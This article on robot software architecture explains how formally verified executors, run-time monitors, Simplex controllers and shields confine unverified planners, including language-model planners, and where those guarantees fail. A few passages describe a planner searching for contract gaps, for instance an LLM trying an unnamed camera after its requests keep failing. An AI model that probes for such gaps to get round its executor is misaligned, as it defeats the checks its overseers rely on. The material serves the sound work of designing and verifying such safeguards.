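# Unverified planners above formally verified executors, in robots and in language model agents

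## Robot software in layers, and what it means to verify one

An autonomous robot works out how to reach the goals that people set for it. Its software includes a planner, which decides what to do next, and an executor, which carries out those decisions using motors and sensors. Engineers would like to prove mathematically that all of this software never does certain dangerous things, but a complete robot is too complex for current methods. One answer is to leave the planner unverified and prove that the executor rejects any dangerous request from it. Roboticists have worked on this approach since the late 1990s. It now also appears in systems where the planner is a language model and the executor is a set of software tools or a robot.

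The executor usually has two parts, which together with the planner make up the common three-layer design. The executive layer, directly below the planner, breaks a plan into elementary steps and supervises them. The functional layer, below that, runs sensing, motion and other basic activities on the hardware. A higher layer controls a lower one by sending requests to start, stop or configure an activity. The layers are separated largely because they work at different speeds. A wheel controller has to respond every few hundredths of a second, while a planner may need far longer to find a good combination of actions.

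### One goal, from plan to wheels

LAAS-CNRS, a public research laboratory in Toulouse, built one of the most thoroughly studied versions of the design. *An Architecture for Autonomy* described it in 1998, with a decision level, an execution level and a functional level, and a separate software tool for each kind of work. IxTeT made plans with times attached, PRS (later OpenPRS) refined tasks and supervised them, and GenoM let programmers build the functional level out of standard modules. The paper presented validation only for the reactive parts of the system.

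The laboratory used a rover named Dala for Mars exploration scenarios. Suppose Dala has to photograph a rock some metres away. IxTeT schedules the tasks: drive there, aim the camera, take the picture, and transmit it while an orbiter is in view. OpenPRS has hand-written procedures for tasks like driving, and uses them to turn the drive into a handful of requests. SetParams and SetSpeed prepare the navigation module, GoTo gives it the target, and TrackSpeedStart makes the wheel module follow the speeds that the navigation module produces.

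A control task inside the navigation module receives the GoTo request, checks its arguments, interrupts any running activity incompatible with the request, and starts a new activity. The activity then calls a short piece of C or C++ code once per cycle until the robot arrives. Modules pass data by writing their latest result to shared memory, where other modules can read it. *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots* (Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues) gives the cycle times for the four modules that close the loop between seeing and moving.

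| Module | Cycle | Reads | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser RF | 200 ms | laser range finder | positions of the nearest obstacles |
| Aspect | 40 ms | obstacle positions | map of nearby obstacles |
| NDD (navigation) | 100 ms | map, current position, target | speed to drive at |
| RFLEX (wheels) | 40 ms | speed | wheel commands, estimated position |

Once GoTo has begun, this loop runs without further input from the layer above. When an activity ends, its module reports success or failure, and OpenPRS moves to the next step or tries a recovery. Modules also report requests they refuse. For example, if OpenPRS sends GoTo before SetParams and SetSpeed have both succeeded, the module returns the error PARAMS-OR-SPEED-NOT-SET and the robot stays where it is. Such rules are part of the interface contract between the layers, which states what each side may assume and what it guarantees in return.

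The line between proved and unproved software varies between systems. LAAS placed OpenPRS, the program that breaks up the plan, in its decisional level with the planner, IxTeT. When Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues (2013), in *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels*, built their verified controller for Dala, they warned that the hand-written procedures in OpenPRS might contain errors and designed the controller to keep its guarantee even if they did. The guarantee therefore began just below OpenPRS. Raïs, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems*, draw the line higher. Their executive layer offers the planner a set of skills, such as "go this distance", and the conditions for starting and continuing each skill are part of a model that a machine can check.

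### Proof, model checking and run-time enforcement

Each test run of a robot covers one set of conditions out of an enormous number. Formal verification is meant to cover all of them at once, by proving that a program, or a mathematical model of it, has a stated property.

One of the rules on the Dala rover is simple enough to prove by hand. The rover's devices share a power supply with a fixed capacity (simulated in the experiments). Before a device starts to draw power, the executor adds the requested amount to the total already in use and rejects the request if the sum would exceed the capacity. The total starts at zero. An accepted request keeps it within capacity because the executor has checked the sum. A rejected request leaves it unchanged, and switching off a device lowers it. So no sequence of requests can push the total over the limit. The proof doesn't depend on any facts about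 the planner, which is why the design is attractive. It does depend on each device drawing no more power than it requested.

Checking each request as it arrives, as in this example, is run-time enforcement. The executor can reject a request, delay it, or interrupt something already under way. Dala's controller rejects a request to move while the high-resolution camera is taking a picture, but stops the rover if a request to communicate with the orbiter arrives while it is moving. An older LAAS controller, R2C, enforced constraints from outside the modules. It kept its own record of the robot's state, based on the requests going down and the reports coming back, and blocked whatever would lead to a forbidden state. Bensalem and colleagues replaced it partly because that record could differ from the actual state of the modules.

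Proofs by hand do not scale to real software, so engineers automate the checking. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model can reach and looks for one that violates a given property. On Dala, the property might be that GoTo never starts before SetSpeed has finished. Bensalem and colleagues had a model checker search their model of the navigation module for any sequence of steps in which GoTo came first. It found none, and because the search was exhaustive, this proves that the property holds in the model. Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Ten components with ten states each allow ten billion combinations, and a robot has many more components. Raïs and colleagues say that nobody can in practice verify a whole robotic system at once, and they check one layer in detail against simplified models of the others.

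A property proved for a model is guaranteed only for that model. According to *assurance cases*, a page on structured safety arguments by the Californian research institute SRI, formal verification establishes that one formal model, typically of the implementation, is consistent with another, typically of the specification. Somebody still has to show that the first model matches the running system and that the second describes what people intended. A model of the robot's surroundings is also always incomplete, as Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues point out, and the guarantee no longer holds once the real surroundings differ from the model.

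Enforcement can itself cause failures, because every rule that makes one component wait for another adds a chance of deadlock, a state in which components wait for each other and none can proceed. Bensalem and colleagues used a verification tool to find a deadlock in Dala's navigation module, in a design that had seemed correct to them. The module had a message handler for incoming requests, a scheduler for running activities, and a timer for each, and the designers had tied the timers together so that they could only tick in step. In one situation, while the module was aborting a GoTo, the handler's timer waited for the handler, the handler for the scheduler, the scheduler for its own timer, and that timer for the handler's timer. The repair was to let the handler's timer miss a tick when it was not ready. Such faults are easy to overlook in testing because they occur only with a particular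 coincidence of timing. A deadlock stopped NASA's Remote Agent, a program in control of a spacecraft, during its flight in 1999.

### "Never" and "eventually"

Most of the properties in these examples require that something never happens, such as the rover moving while it takes a high-resolution picture. Computer scientists call these safety properties, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Liveness properties, by contrast, require that something eventually happens, such as the rover reaching the rock.

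Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as the set of sequences that have it. P is a safety property if every execution outside P violates it irreversibly at some identifiable point. In symbols, if an execution σ is not in P, then there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation β, give a sequence outside P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that α followed by β is in P. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the rover reaches the rock without ever leaving the mapped area" combines the safety property that the rover never leaves the mapped area with the liveness property that it eventually reaches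 the rock.

The two kinds also need different proofs. A safety proof shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it, as in the argument about Dala's power supply. A liveness proof has to show progress, for instance by showing that some quantity shrinks at every step and cannot shrink for ever.

The difference between safety and liveness matters a good deal for a robot with an unproved planner. An executor that checks requests sees only what has happened so far, and no finite past can violate a liveness property, so the executor can never refuse a request on those grounds. It can enforce safety properties, but a robot that refuses every request and stays parked satisfies every rule against moving at the wrong time. Deadlock freedom, which Alpern and Schneider count as a safety property because the deadlock is itself the bad thing, helps exclude that outcome. But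 a robot free of deadlock may still wander about and never reach the rock, and whether it gets there depends on the planner.

Engineers can prove some "eventually" properties about an executor, provided the model contains the right facts. Raïs and colleagues take a robot with a single skill, goto, and a battery that nothing recharges. The robot must eventually stop executing goto, but this property failed in their first model, which left out battery drain. It held once they added two variables, the distance still to travel and the battery level, and made each metre use two units of charge. A battery that starts with ten units then allows five metres in all, after which every new request fails. The property also held in the smaller model when they assumed that, from some moment on, the battery stays at its critical level. In both cases, somebody has to supply a fact about batteries that the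 executive layer's software does not contain.

### Why the proofs began at the bottom

Félix Ingrand of LAAS, who took part in most of this work, defended the choice of where to start in *Verification of Autonomous Robots, a Roboticist Bottom Up Approach*, the summary of a 2019 talk. He calls complete verification of a robot's software "out of reach for now" and proposes to begin with the functional components and build upwards. He admits this is more modest than methods that start from a specification of the whole robot.

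The functional layer is worth verifying because it controls the hardware, so a mistake higher up can do physical harm only through the requests it sends down. Bensalem and colleagues worried about whether a nursing robot could start at full throttle while an elderly person was leaning on it, or whether a robot arm could open its gripper while holding a cup of coffee. The functional layer is also more stable. Procedures change with each mission, while the same modules for lasers and wheels are reused. All GenoM modules are built from one generic template, so a formal model of the template yields a model of each module automatically. According to Ingrand, this was partly luck, since roboticists had used GenoM for some 20 years before its designers realised that its strict specifications made this possible.

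The figures give little support to the occasional claim that the lower layers are smaller. *Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Ingrand, 2019) describes a patrol robot called Minnie whose functional layer has nine components and about 14,000 lines of the C code that its activities call, or 200,000 lines with the libraries. The proofs on Dala cover only a small part of the lower layer, namely the order and timing in which the modules run pieces of code, and not the calculations inside those pieces. Size can even be a reason to verify the deciding part instead. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist who verifies that part of autonomous systems, said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (*Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, 2014) that the intention is to keep it as small as possible because proof methods scale poorly.

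Ingrand passed over the planner because he thought most models that robots use for deliberation, apart from learned ones, were already open to formal checking, not because he thought the planner was the harder problem. A classical planner works from a written description of each action, which lists the conditions under which the robot can take it and the changes it brings about. The planner searches this description for a way to reach a goal, much as a model checker searches for a way to reach a forbidden state. Ingrand (2024), in *Proskill*, notes that most planners already perform some kind of model verification, and Bensalem and colleagues mention an earlier study that used a verification tool as the planner. The planning program can still contain errors, and the description can still misstate what an action does. But methods for checking both existed, so leaving a classical planner unverified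 was largely a decision about where to direct effort. Some groups did use such methods. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), for example, applies a verification method to the deciding component itself in several autonomous systems.

LAAS has since moved its proofs up to the skills that sit between the planner and the functional modules, the place OpenPRS occupied on Dala. These skills are written in a language called *Proskill*. A drone's take-off skill, for example, starts only if the drone is on the ground and not already moving, its battery is good and its position is known. The skill stops if the battery becomes critical during take-off, and raises an error if take-off lasts less than one second or more than three. A translator turns such skills into a formal model. Ingrand proved properties of a survey mission on that model and then flew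 the drone by executing the same model, which removes one place where the running program could differ from what was proved.

Learned models remain hard to verify. LAAS-CNRS's *Decisional Architectures*, a summary of the group's programme, lists them first among the open challenges, whether a robot uses them to perceive or to decide, because small changes in the input can produce false results. *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, adds that learned models are hard to analyse because they are hard to explain. A language model that plans is a learned model whose choices come from billions of numerical weights, and it contains no written list of actions and conditions for a checker to search. No proof comparable to the check of a classical planning model is available, so a designer who wants guarantees has to get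 them from the executor.

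## The confinement argument and its five premises

A guarantee that comes from the executor alone has to hold whatever the planner does. The exact claim is that for every planner P, if the environment meets the assumptions A, then P, the executor and the environment together always satisfy the property φ. With E for the executor and W for the environment, this becomes

∀P ∀W: if W ⊨ A, then P ∥ E ∥ W ⊨ φ

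where ∥ joins components that run together and ⊨ means "satisfies". Here φ is a safety property, for example that the rover never moves while it takes a high-resolution picture. If the claim is true of a system, the executor confines the planner, because no sequence of requests can make the system break φ.

The claim is strong mainly because it holds for every planner, including one that sends requests at random and one whose programmer wants to wreck the robot. It also holds for planners that nobody has written yet, so engineers can replace the planner without repeating the proof.

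Bensalem and colleagues made this claim for the Dala rover, writing that once designers have added their safety rules, "the functional level will not reach unsafe states, even if bugs exist" in the programs above it. A state is unsafe here if one of those rules forbids it. The team also injected faults during a run on the real rover. The controller kept the rover out of the forbidden states and reported the faults to OpenPRS, which took corrective action. But the claim covers every planner, so it depends on a proof and cannot rest on a few injected faults.

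### A proof with two flags

A simplified version of Dala's camera rule shows how such a proof works. The executor keeps two flags, *moving* and *photographing*, which both start as false. The planner can send four requests.

| Request | The executor accepts it if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| start moving | *photographing* is false | *moving* becomes true |
| stop moving | always | *moving* becomes false |
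| start photograph | *moving* is false | *photographing* becomes true |
| end photograph | always | *photographing* becomes false |

A rejected request changes neither flag, and the executor finishes handling each request before it reads the next. The property φ is that the two flags are never both true.

The proof is by induction on the number of requests the executor has handled. After zero requests, both flags are false, so φ holds. Now suppose φ holds after n requests, and consider the next one.

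- If the executor rejects it, the flags stay as they were and φ still holds.
- If it is "stop moving" or "end photograph", at least one flag is false afterwards.
- If the executor accepts "start moving", *photographing* was false when the executor checked it. The request does not touch that flag, so it is still false.
- If the executor accepts "start photograph", the same reasoning applies with the flags exchanged.

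So φ holds after n + 1 requests, and by induction after any number of them. The only fact about the planner used in this proof is that everything it sends is one of the four requests. φ also still holds when an activity ends by itself, since that only makes a flag false.

The proof would fail if the executor could handle two requests at once. The wheel module could read *photographing* as false while the camera module read *moving* as false. Both would accept their requests, and both flags would become true. This could have happened on Dala, because every module has its own message handler. Bensalem and colleagues therefore added a semaphore, a token that only one handler can hold at a time. A handler takes the token when it reads a request and returns it after dealing with the request. Without the token, they note, no rule could guarantee that two activities never start together.

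The same proof works when the executor interrupts an activity, as Dala's does when it stops the rover to talk to the orbiter. One rule aborts the movement, and a separate rule lets communication start only when the movement is no longer active. If the executor aborted the movement and began transmitting in the same step, the rover would violate φ until its wheels stopped.

### What the conclusion about a real rover needs

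The induction is about two variables in a program. Five premises connect it to the claim that a rover never takes a blurred picture, or to any other claim about harm in the world.

1. Every action of the planner on the world passes through the executor.
2. The contract rules out the harm that matters.
3. The running executor enforces the contract.
4. The environment meets the assumptions A.
5. The executor always has a safe response left.

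Complete mediation, the condition that every action passes through the executor, is easy to violate. If the planner can also write directly to the motor driver, the rover can move while *moving* is false. The induction is still correct, but it covers only the requests that the executor receives.

Whether the contract rules out the right harm is a matter of judgement. Dala's actual rule applies only to the high-resolution camera, because the rover is meant to use its panoramic camera while driving. The rule identifies the high-resolution camera by comparing the camera name in the request with "Marlin". If engineers fitted another high-resolution camera under a different name, the rover could take blurred pictures with it, and every proof about the rule would still be valid. A contract also doesn't prevent harms that none of its rules mention, and a planner can cause such harms using only permitted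 requests.

The link between the flags and the hardware depends on unverified code. On Dala, an activity's flag becomes false when the activity reaches the end of its cycle. The proofs don't cover the code that shuts the activity down just before that. If that code returned while the wheels were still turning, the executor would allow a photograph too early.

Even with correct code, the rover might slide on loose sand with its motors off, so the proof must assume that a rover with stopped wheels stays where it is. Such an assumption must not depend on the planner's good behaviour. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, gives a test for this dependence. Each component makes claims that hold if certain assumptions do. A component is independent of another if its assumptions are logically independent of the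 other's claims. Suppose the rover's executor assumes that the ground is level, and the ground is level only because the planner avoids slopes. The executor then depends on the planner, and the guarantee no longer holds for every planner.

In the example with two flags, the executor always has a safe response, because rejecting a request changes nothing. But if a rover is driving towards a ledge, rejecting the planner's next request leaves it driving towards the ledge. Checking that φ holds now is therefore not enough. The designers have to find a set S of states, all satisfying φ, such that for any state in S and any request, the executor has a response that keeps the system in S, whatever the environment does within A.

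For the rover and the ledge, S contains the states in which the ledge is at least v²/2b away, which is the distance a rover with speed v and braking deceleration b needs to stop. At 1 metre per second, with a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², this distance is 1 metre. An executor that checks ten times a second has to allow another 0.1 metres for the distance the rover covers between checks. If the executor waits until the ledge is half a metre away, the rover has not yet violated φ, but no response can prevent a violation.

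Formal tools help most with enforcing the contract and finding a safe response, where they prove facts about models of the system. Engineers have to establish complete mediation by examining how the system's parts connect, justify the assumptions by measurement, and justify the choice of contract by reasoning about what could go wrong.

### Plan checkers, backup controllers and shields

Confinement by an executor is one of several ways to use a component that nobody can verify. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, distinguish such mechanisms by whether they act before the system uses a plan, at the moment of execution, or while execution continues. All of these designs put something trusted between the planner and the world, but they require different proofs.

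| Design | Response to a bad decision | What designers must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Confining executor | rejects or delays the request, or interrupts an activity | no sequence of requests breaks φ, given A |
| Plan checker | rejects the plan before it starts | the checker approves no bad plan, and actions have the effects it predicts |
| Simplex or run-time assurance | hands control to a trusted controller | the switch comes early enough, and the trusted controller can recover from there |
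| Shield | replaces the action with a safe one | the model covers what the system can do, and a safe action always exists |

A plan checker evaluates the predicted results of a plan. In an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, as described by Samani and Atkeson, GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, wrote plans for rearranging toy blocks. A conventional program checked each plan against the rules of the task and the goal. Only 40 of 100 first attempts were valid, but 88 were valid after GPT-4 revised them using the checker's feedback. At either rate, a robot that executed only plans approved by this checker would execute only valid ones. That guarantee disappears if the checker is unreliable. When GPT-4 checked the plans instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones.

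Because a plan checker examines the whole plan, it can also confirm that the plan reaches the goal. But the checker relies on predictions, which may be wrong. If a block slips while the robot carries out an approved plan, the remaining steps may no longer be valid. An executor instead checks each request against the state of the system when the request arrives. Designers of software agents use both approaches for tool calls.

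In the Simplex architecture, a simple trusted controller can take over from a complex one. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998, and the idea of using "simplicity to control complexity" to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

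Sha explains the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting method but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item. When the fast program finishes, a quick check tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow method sorts the list instead. The whole system is "provably correct for all possible new sorting components", and Sha adds that the new component could even be a human being.

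This claim also holds "for every" case, as the confinement claim does, but its result is stronger. The verified sorting method can do the entire job, so the list always ends up sorted, whereas refusing requests only prevents bad outcomes.

Physical control is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution is to accept a command if it would leave the system within the stability margin, the region where the simple controller can keep the system stable. His example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle. Sha lists three things to verify: that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the trusted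 parts, that the trusted parts run on time, and that the simple controller works despite every fault the designers have considered.

Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. ASTM's standard for it, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents it as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. A safety monitor watches the aircraft or the complex function and, if it detects misbehaviour, a switch gives control to a recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the drafting of this edition, set out a condition called coverage. At every point where the complex function may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers have to build it or forbid operation at that point. Coverage applies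 the requirement for a safe response across the aircraft's whole range of operation.

The standard requires these parts to meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets, but it does not require a mathematical proof of them. Nagarajan and colleagues say this is the same level that the complex function would have needed. The assurance work moves from the complex function to components that should be easier to assure.

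In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a version with a formally verified overseer. Their four-wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store and runs on ROS, widely used software for connecting robot programs. An ordinary navigation program steers the robot, and sensor noise can cause unsafe movements. A separate safety program has one rule, which is to stop the robot at once if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. An interceptor between the navigation program and the wheels normally passes on every speed command, but after a stop signal it sends zero speed instead.

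Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove that whenever the safety program believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. They used a second tool to prove that a model of the interceptor sends only zero speed while a stop request is in force and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The safety program had to intervene repeatedly in simulation, and in the laboratory the robot stopped every time the researchers moved an obstacle into its way.

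The proofs establish less than the rule requires. The rule uses the word "immediately", but the model checker cannot express explicit times, so the proved property uses "eventually". A robot that hits the wall and then stops would satisfy it. The property also concerns the program's belief that the robot has stopped, which the program records directly after the stop command, without measuring the wheels. Neither proof includes a speed or a braking distance. With the same brakes as the rover approaching the ledge, the robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving at about 0.22 metres per second or slower.

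Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the lack of timing and several other limits. The safety program shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation program it oversees, so one fault could disable both. Their model of the interceptor leaves out how ROS delivers messages, so the proof does not cover complete mediation. They also point out that a robot stopped next to a hazard may not be safe.

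*Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as a run-time mechanism that treats the program choosing the actions as a black box and overrides an action only if the system would otherwise violate its specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies this older idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. Its algorithm builds a shield automatically from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shielded programs performed at least as well as the unshielded ones in every scenario, and most of them learned better.

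The weak point is the simplified model. The shield needs information about which actions are unsafe in which situations, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that no method can avoid this requirement when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. Dala's camera rule needs much less information, because it only compares activities that the executor starts and stops. The more a rule concerns the outside world, the more a confining executor must depend, as a shield does, on a model of how that world responds.

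Besides preventing bad events, a shield with such a model can sometimes steer the system towards a goal by replacing actions. *Follow the STARs* covers ω-regular specifications, which can require that something eventually happens.

### The case for verifying the decision-maker

Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues instead verify the component that decides, which in their approach is a rational agent, a program written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of an agent that wants to eat. If it believes that it has money and no food, its rule is to go to the shop, buy food, go home and eat. Anyone can read such a program and see why it chose an action. A model checker can also check every possible execution of the program, with every combination of information that its sensors might supply.

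They also prove a different property. The usual safety requirement is □¬bad, meaning that at every moment nothing bad happens. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* replaces it with □**B**¬bad, meaning that at every moment the agent *believes* that nothing bad happens. This guarantees something about the agent's decisions but not about their effects, which require a separate analysis of the control system. In many of the paper's applications, that system is already trusted. Bensalem and colleagues did the reverse on Dala, where they distrusted the deciding programs and proved properties of the layer below.

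Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the weaker property because no model of the world is exact, so a proof about real effects rests on assumptions that may be hard to find in the model. They also compare the agent with a human operator. People consider someone to be acting safely if they use the available information and competently make the safest choice. A proof about beliefs distinguishes a robot that causes harm because its information was wrong from one that had information about the danger and went ahead, and they write that "few safeguards can protect us" if a robot is "vindictive".

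A verified decision-maker could also detect when the assumptions behind a guarantee stop being true. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose an agent that carries a model of its own robot and of the limits within which regulators approved it. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but starts reporting only 10 times, the agent can identify the sensor as faulty. It can then tell the operator, change the mission or ignore the sensor. An executor with a fixed contract does this only if its designers anticipated that fault.

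Alves and colleagues give a further reason from aviation. In 2016 an Emirates airliner crashed while abandoning a landing. They mention speculation that the landing-gear system had classified the aircraft as airborne and let the wheels retract, while the go-around thrust system had classified it as on the ground and withheld power. If so, each system acted correctly on its own classification, but the combination was disastrous. Alves and colleagues recommend giving the lower functions explicit requirements and proofs, as in the confinement design, but they also want an assured component at the top that gives all of these functions the same picture of the situation. They first suggest that this component could be little more than a sequencer, but after considering emergencies such as the loss of air data on Air France flight 447, they conclude that it has to plan.

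The main reply is that a verified decision-maker still needs a reliable executor. Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues accept that an agent with a false belief can drive into a wall without choosing any action it believes is unsafe. Their proof must also be repeated for each new version of the agent, whereas ASTM expects run-time assurance to let engineers upgrade a complex function with little change to its approval. If the five premises hold, confinement does protect against a vindictive planner, at least for the harms φ covers.

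Despite this reply, verifying the planner can still be useful, because an executor cannot check whether permitted requests serve the mission or waste the battery. When people have written the planner as explicit rules, proofs about the planner and proofs about the executor support each other, and the main argument against doing both is the effort required.

With a language model as planner, the choice largely disappears. Fisher, Dennis and Webster proposed rational agents partly because systems controlled by neural networks act for reasons that are "often quite opaque", and a language model is a neural network. A proof about beliefs needs known rules that lead from beliefs to decisions, and the reasons a language model writes out for its choices are not such rules. Confinement doesn't need them because, as Samani and Atkeson put it, an independently verified mechanism acts on whatever the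 model produces and so does not rely on the model's reliability.

Part of the case for rational agents still holds if the agent has a different job. In *Safe-ROS*, which Dennis also co-wrote, a verified rational agent oversees an unverified navigation program. A similar agent could stand between a language model and a robot and decide which of the model's requests to pass on. The agent would then be part of the executor, and its proof would cover its own decisions but not the language model's. It would also need rules that people can write down. Benjumea and colleagues say that writing such rules is often possible in nuclear work, where operations are tightly constrained, but may not be possible elsewhere.

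The warning about vindictive robots also applies here. The confinement claim covers a planner that searches for gaps, but the evidence for its premises often comes from accidental faults. A hand-written planner with a bug might never use a camera that the contract fails to name, but a language model that has to deliver a picture may try that camera if its requests for the usual one keep returning errors.

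## What the planner may request, and when

Before an executor can refuse a request, engineers have to write down which requests are acceptable and when. They usually write these rules as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G). A describes the environment in which a component has to work, and G describes what the component guarantees there.

Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, give the standard definition. A behaviour is one possible history of all the variables in a system, and A, G and the component M are all sets of behaviours. M fulfils the contract if

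M ∩ A ⊆ G

The contract requires everything the component can do to lie within G whenever the surroundings satisfy A, and requires nothing of the component otherwise.

### How two contracts fit together

Suppose a rover's navigation module assumes that its obstacle map is accurate, and guarantees never to ask for more than 0.5 metres per second. The wheel module assumes that nobody asks it for more than 1 metre per second, and guarantees that the wheels turn at most 5% faster than requested. If (A₁, G₁) is the navigation contract and (A₂, G₂) the wheel contract, then the two modules together need the assumption

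(A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂)

A₁ ∩ A₂ contains the behaviours in which both assumptions hold. The other two terms contain behaviours in which a module's assumption held and the module still broke its guarantee, which a correct module never does. Any behaviour with an accurate map is in A₁ ∩ A₂ if the requested speed is at most 1 metre per second, and in A₁ ∩ ¬G₁ if the speed is above 0.5. Every speed satisfies at least one of these conditions, so the pair needs only an accurate map from outside, and the rover never exceeds 0.525 metres per second. The navigation module's guarantee discharges the wheel module's assumption. If the navigation module had guaranteed only that the speed would be at most 2 metres per second, speeds between 1 and 2 would have remained uncovered, and the engineers would have had to change one of the modules.

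According to *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024), contracts let engineers analyse a whole system without considering how each component works inside, as long as each one meets its own contract.

Not every pair of contracts composes. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) requires at minimum that the combined assumption not be empty, since otherwise no environment would suit the pair. Incer and colleagues built a stricter tool, which rejects two components that produce the same output and loops in which each component's assumptions depend on the other's output. Dala has such a loop, because the navigation module reads a position derived from the wheel module's estimate, and the wheel module follows the speed that the navigation module sets. If each contract assumed that the other module's output was good, both modules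 could produce bad output without either one breaking its contract.

An executor that confines an unproved planner needs a contract whose assumption, A, does not restrict the order or timing of requests. In ordinary software, the rule about GoTo would probably go into A, requiring the caller to send SetParams and SetSpeed first. With an unproved planner, the first badly ordered request would make A false and release the executor from its guarantee, G. The rule therefore has to go into G, so that GoTo never starts unless SetParams and SetSpeed have both succeeded, whatever requests arrive. The executor can guarantee this only if it is free to refuse requests.

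### Sensible requests at the wrong moment

A planner can break such rules even when its plan is reasonable. Suppose IxTeT allows four minutes for a drive and schedules a photograph straight afterwards, but loose sand slows the rover and the drive takes five. If the procedure requests the photograph on schedule, the rover will still be moving.

Powell, Arlat and colleagues call such a request untimely in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*. In the LAAS design, the upper layers may send a request at any time and do not wait for its outcome. This keeps the planner's computations manageable by letting it use an abstract model of the robot and run more slowly than the hardware. But the state on which it based a decision may have changed by the time the request arrives. While a planner spends two seconds revising a plan, Dala's wheel module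 completes 50 cycles.

Untimely requests are harder to catch than requests with bad arguments. A simple check on the number catches a speed outside the permitted range, but checking a request to start moving requires knowing what else the robot is doing. Powell and colleagues give the example of an observation satellite that should not fire its thrusters unless its camera lens is protected.

### Five kinds of timing rule

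The same researchers identify five basic types of rule for timing. Here x and y stand for types of activity.

| Type | Rule | Rover example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | x may start only if a stated condition is true when the request for x arrives | GoTo starts only after SetParams and SetSpeed have succeeded |
| Excluded start | x may not start while y is running | the rover may not set off while the camera is taking a picture |
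| Excluded execution | x may run only as long as nobody requests y | a running GoTo ends when a Stop request arrives |
| Exclusion | x may not start while y is running, and a request for y ends x | driving always gives way to communication with the orbiter |
| Mutual exclusion | x and y never run at the same time | driving and high-resolution photography never overlap |

The version of Dala that Powell and colleagues studied had 21 such rules, all of them preconditions, excluded executions or mutual exclusions. GenoM enforced some of these. It required every module to complete an initialisation request before the module could start any activity, and it interrupted any activity overruled by a new request in the same module. GenoM alone could not enforce rules about the order of particular activities or about activities that must not overlap.

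The names of the types are easy to confuse. For example, an excluded start prevents the rover from setting off during a photograph, but it does not prevent a photograph from starting during a drive. The table below shows what the executor does in each situation under the four types that relate two activities. Mutual exclusion appears twice because Powell and colleagues distinguish two ways to enforce it.

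| Type | y is running and a request for x arrives | x is running and a request for y arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded start | reject or queue x | start y alongside x |
| Excluded execution | start x alongside y | interrupt x, start y |
| Exclusion | reject or queue x | interrupt x, start y |
| Mutual exclusion by rejection | reject x | reject y |
| Mutual exclusion by interruption | interrupt y, start x | interrupt x, start y |

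Exclusion combines an excluded start with an excluded execution, so y always has priority. Mutual exclusion by rejection is two excluded starts, one in each direction.

### Rejecting, queueing and interrupting

The executor can enforce an excluded execution only by interrupting x, because x is already running when the request for y arrives. For an excluded start or a precondition, it can reject or queue the request. It can also sometimes make a precondition true itself. For example, the satellite's executor could close the lens cover and then fire the thrusters. Closing the cover is an action the planner never requested, so the designers would need to show that it is safe too.

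Powell and colleagues mention queueing requests but do not consider it viable in practice, because it can harm real-time performance. A queued request can also be out of date by the time it runs. If the executor holds a request to photograph a rock until the drive ends, the rover may have passed the rock by then, or the planner may have changed its plan.

That leaves rejection and interruption. Rejection gives priority to the activity already running, which suits a high-resolution photograph because movement would blur it. Interruption gives priority to the latest request, which suits communication because the orbiter is only in view for a limited time, while the rover can resume its drive later. Under rejection, however, an activity that never ends can block another for ever. Under interruption, a planner that keeps alternating between "drive" and "communicate" could prevent both from ever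 finishing without breaking the mutual exclusion rule.

Interruption is also the riskier mechanism, since it changes what the robot is doing. A stopped robot is not always safe, so Benjumea and colleagues say a full safety argument has to define the safe states and recovery procedures.

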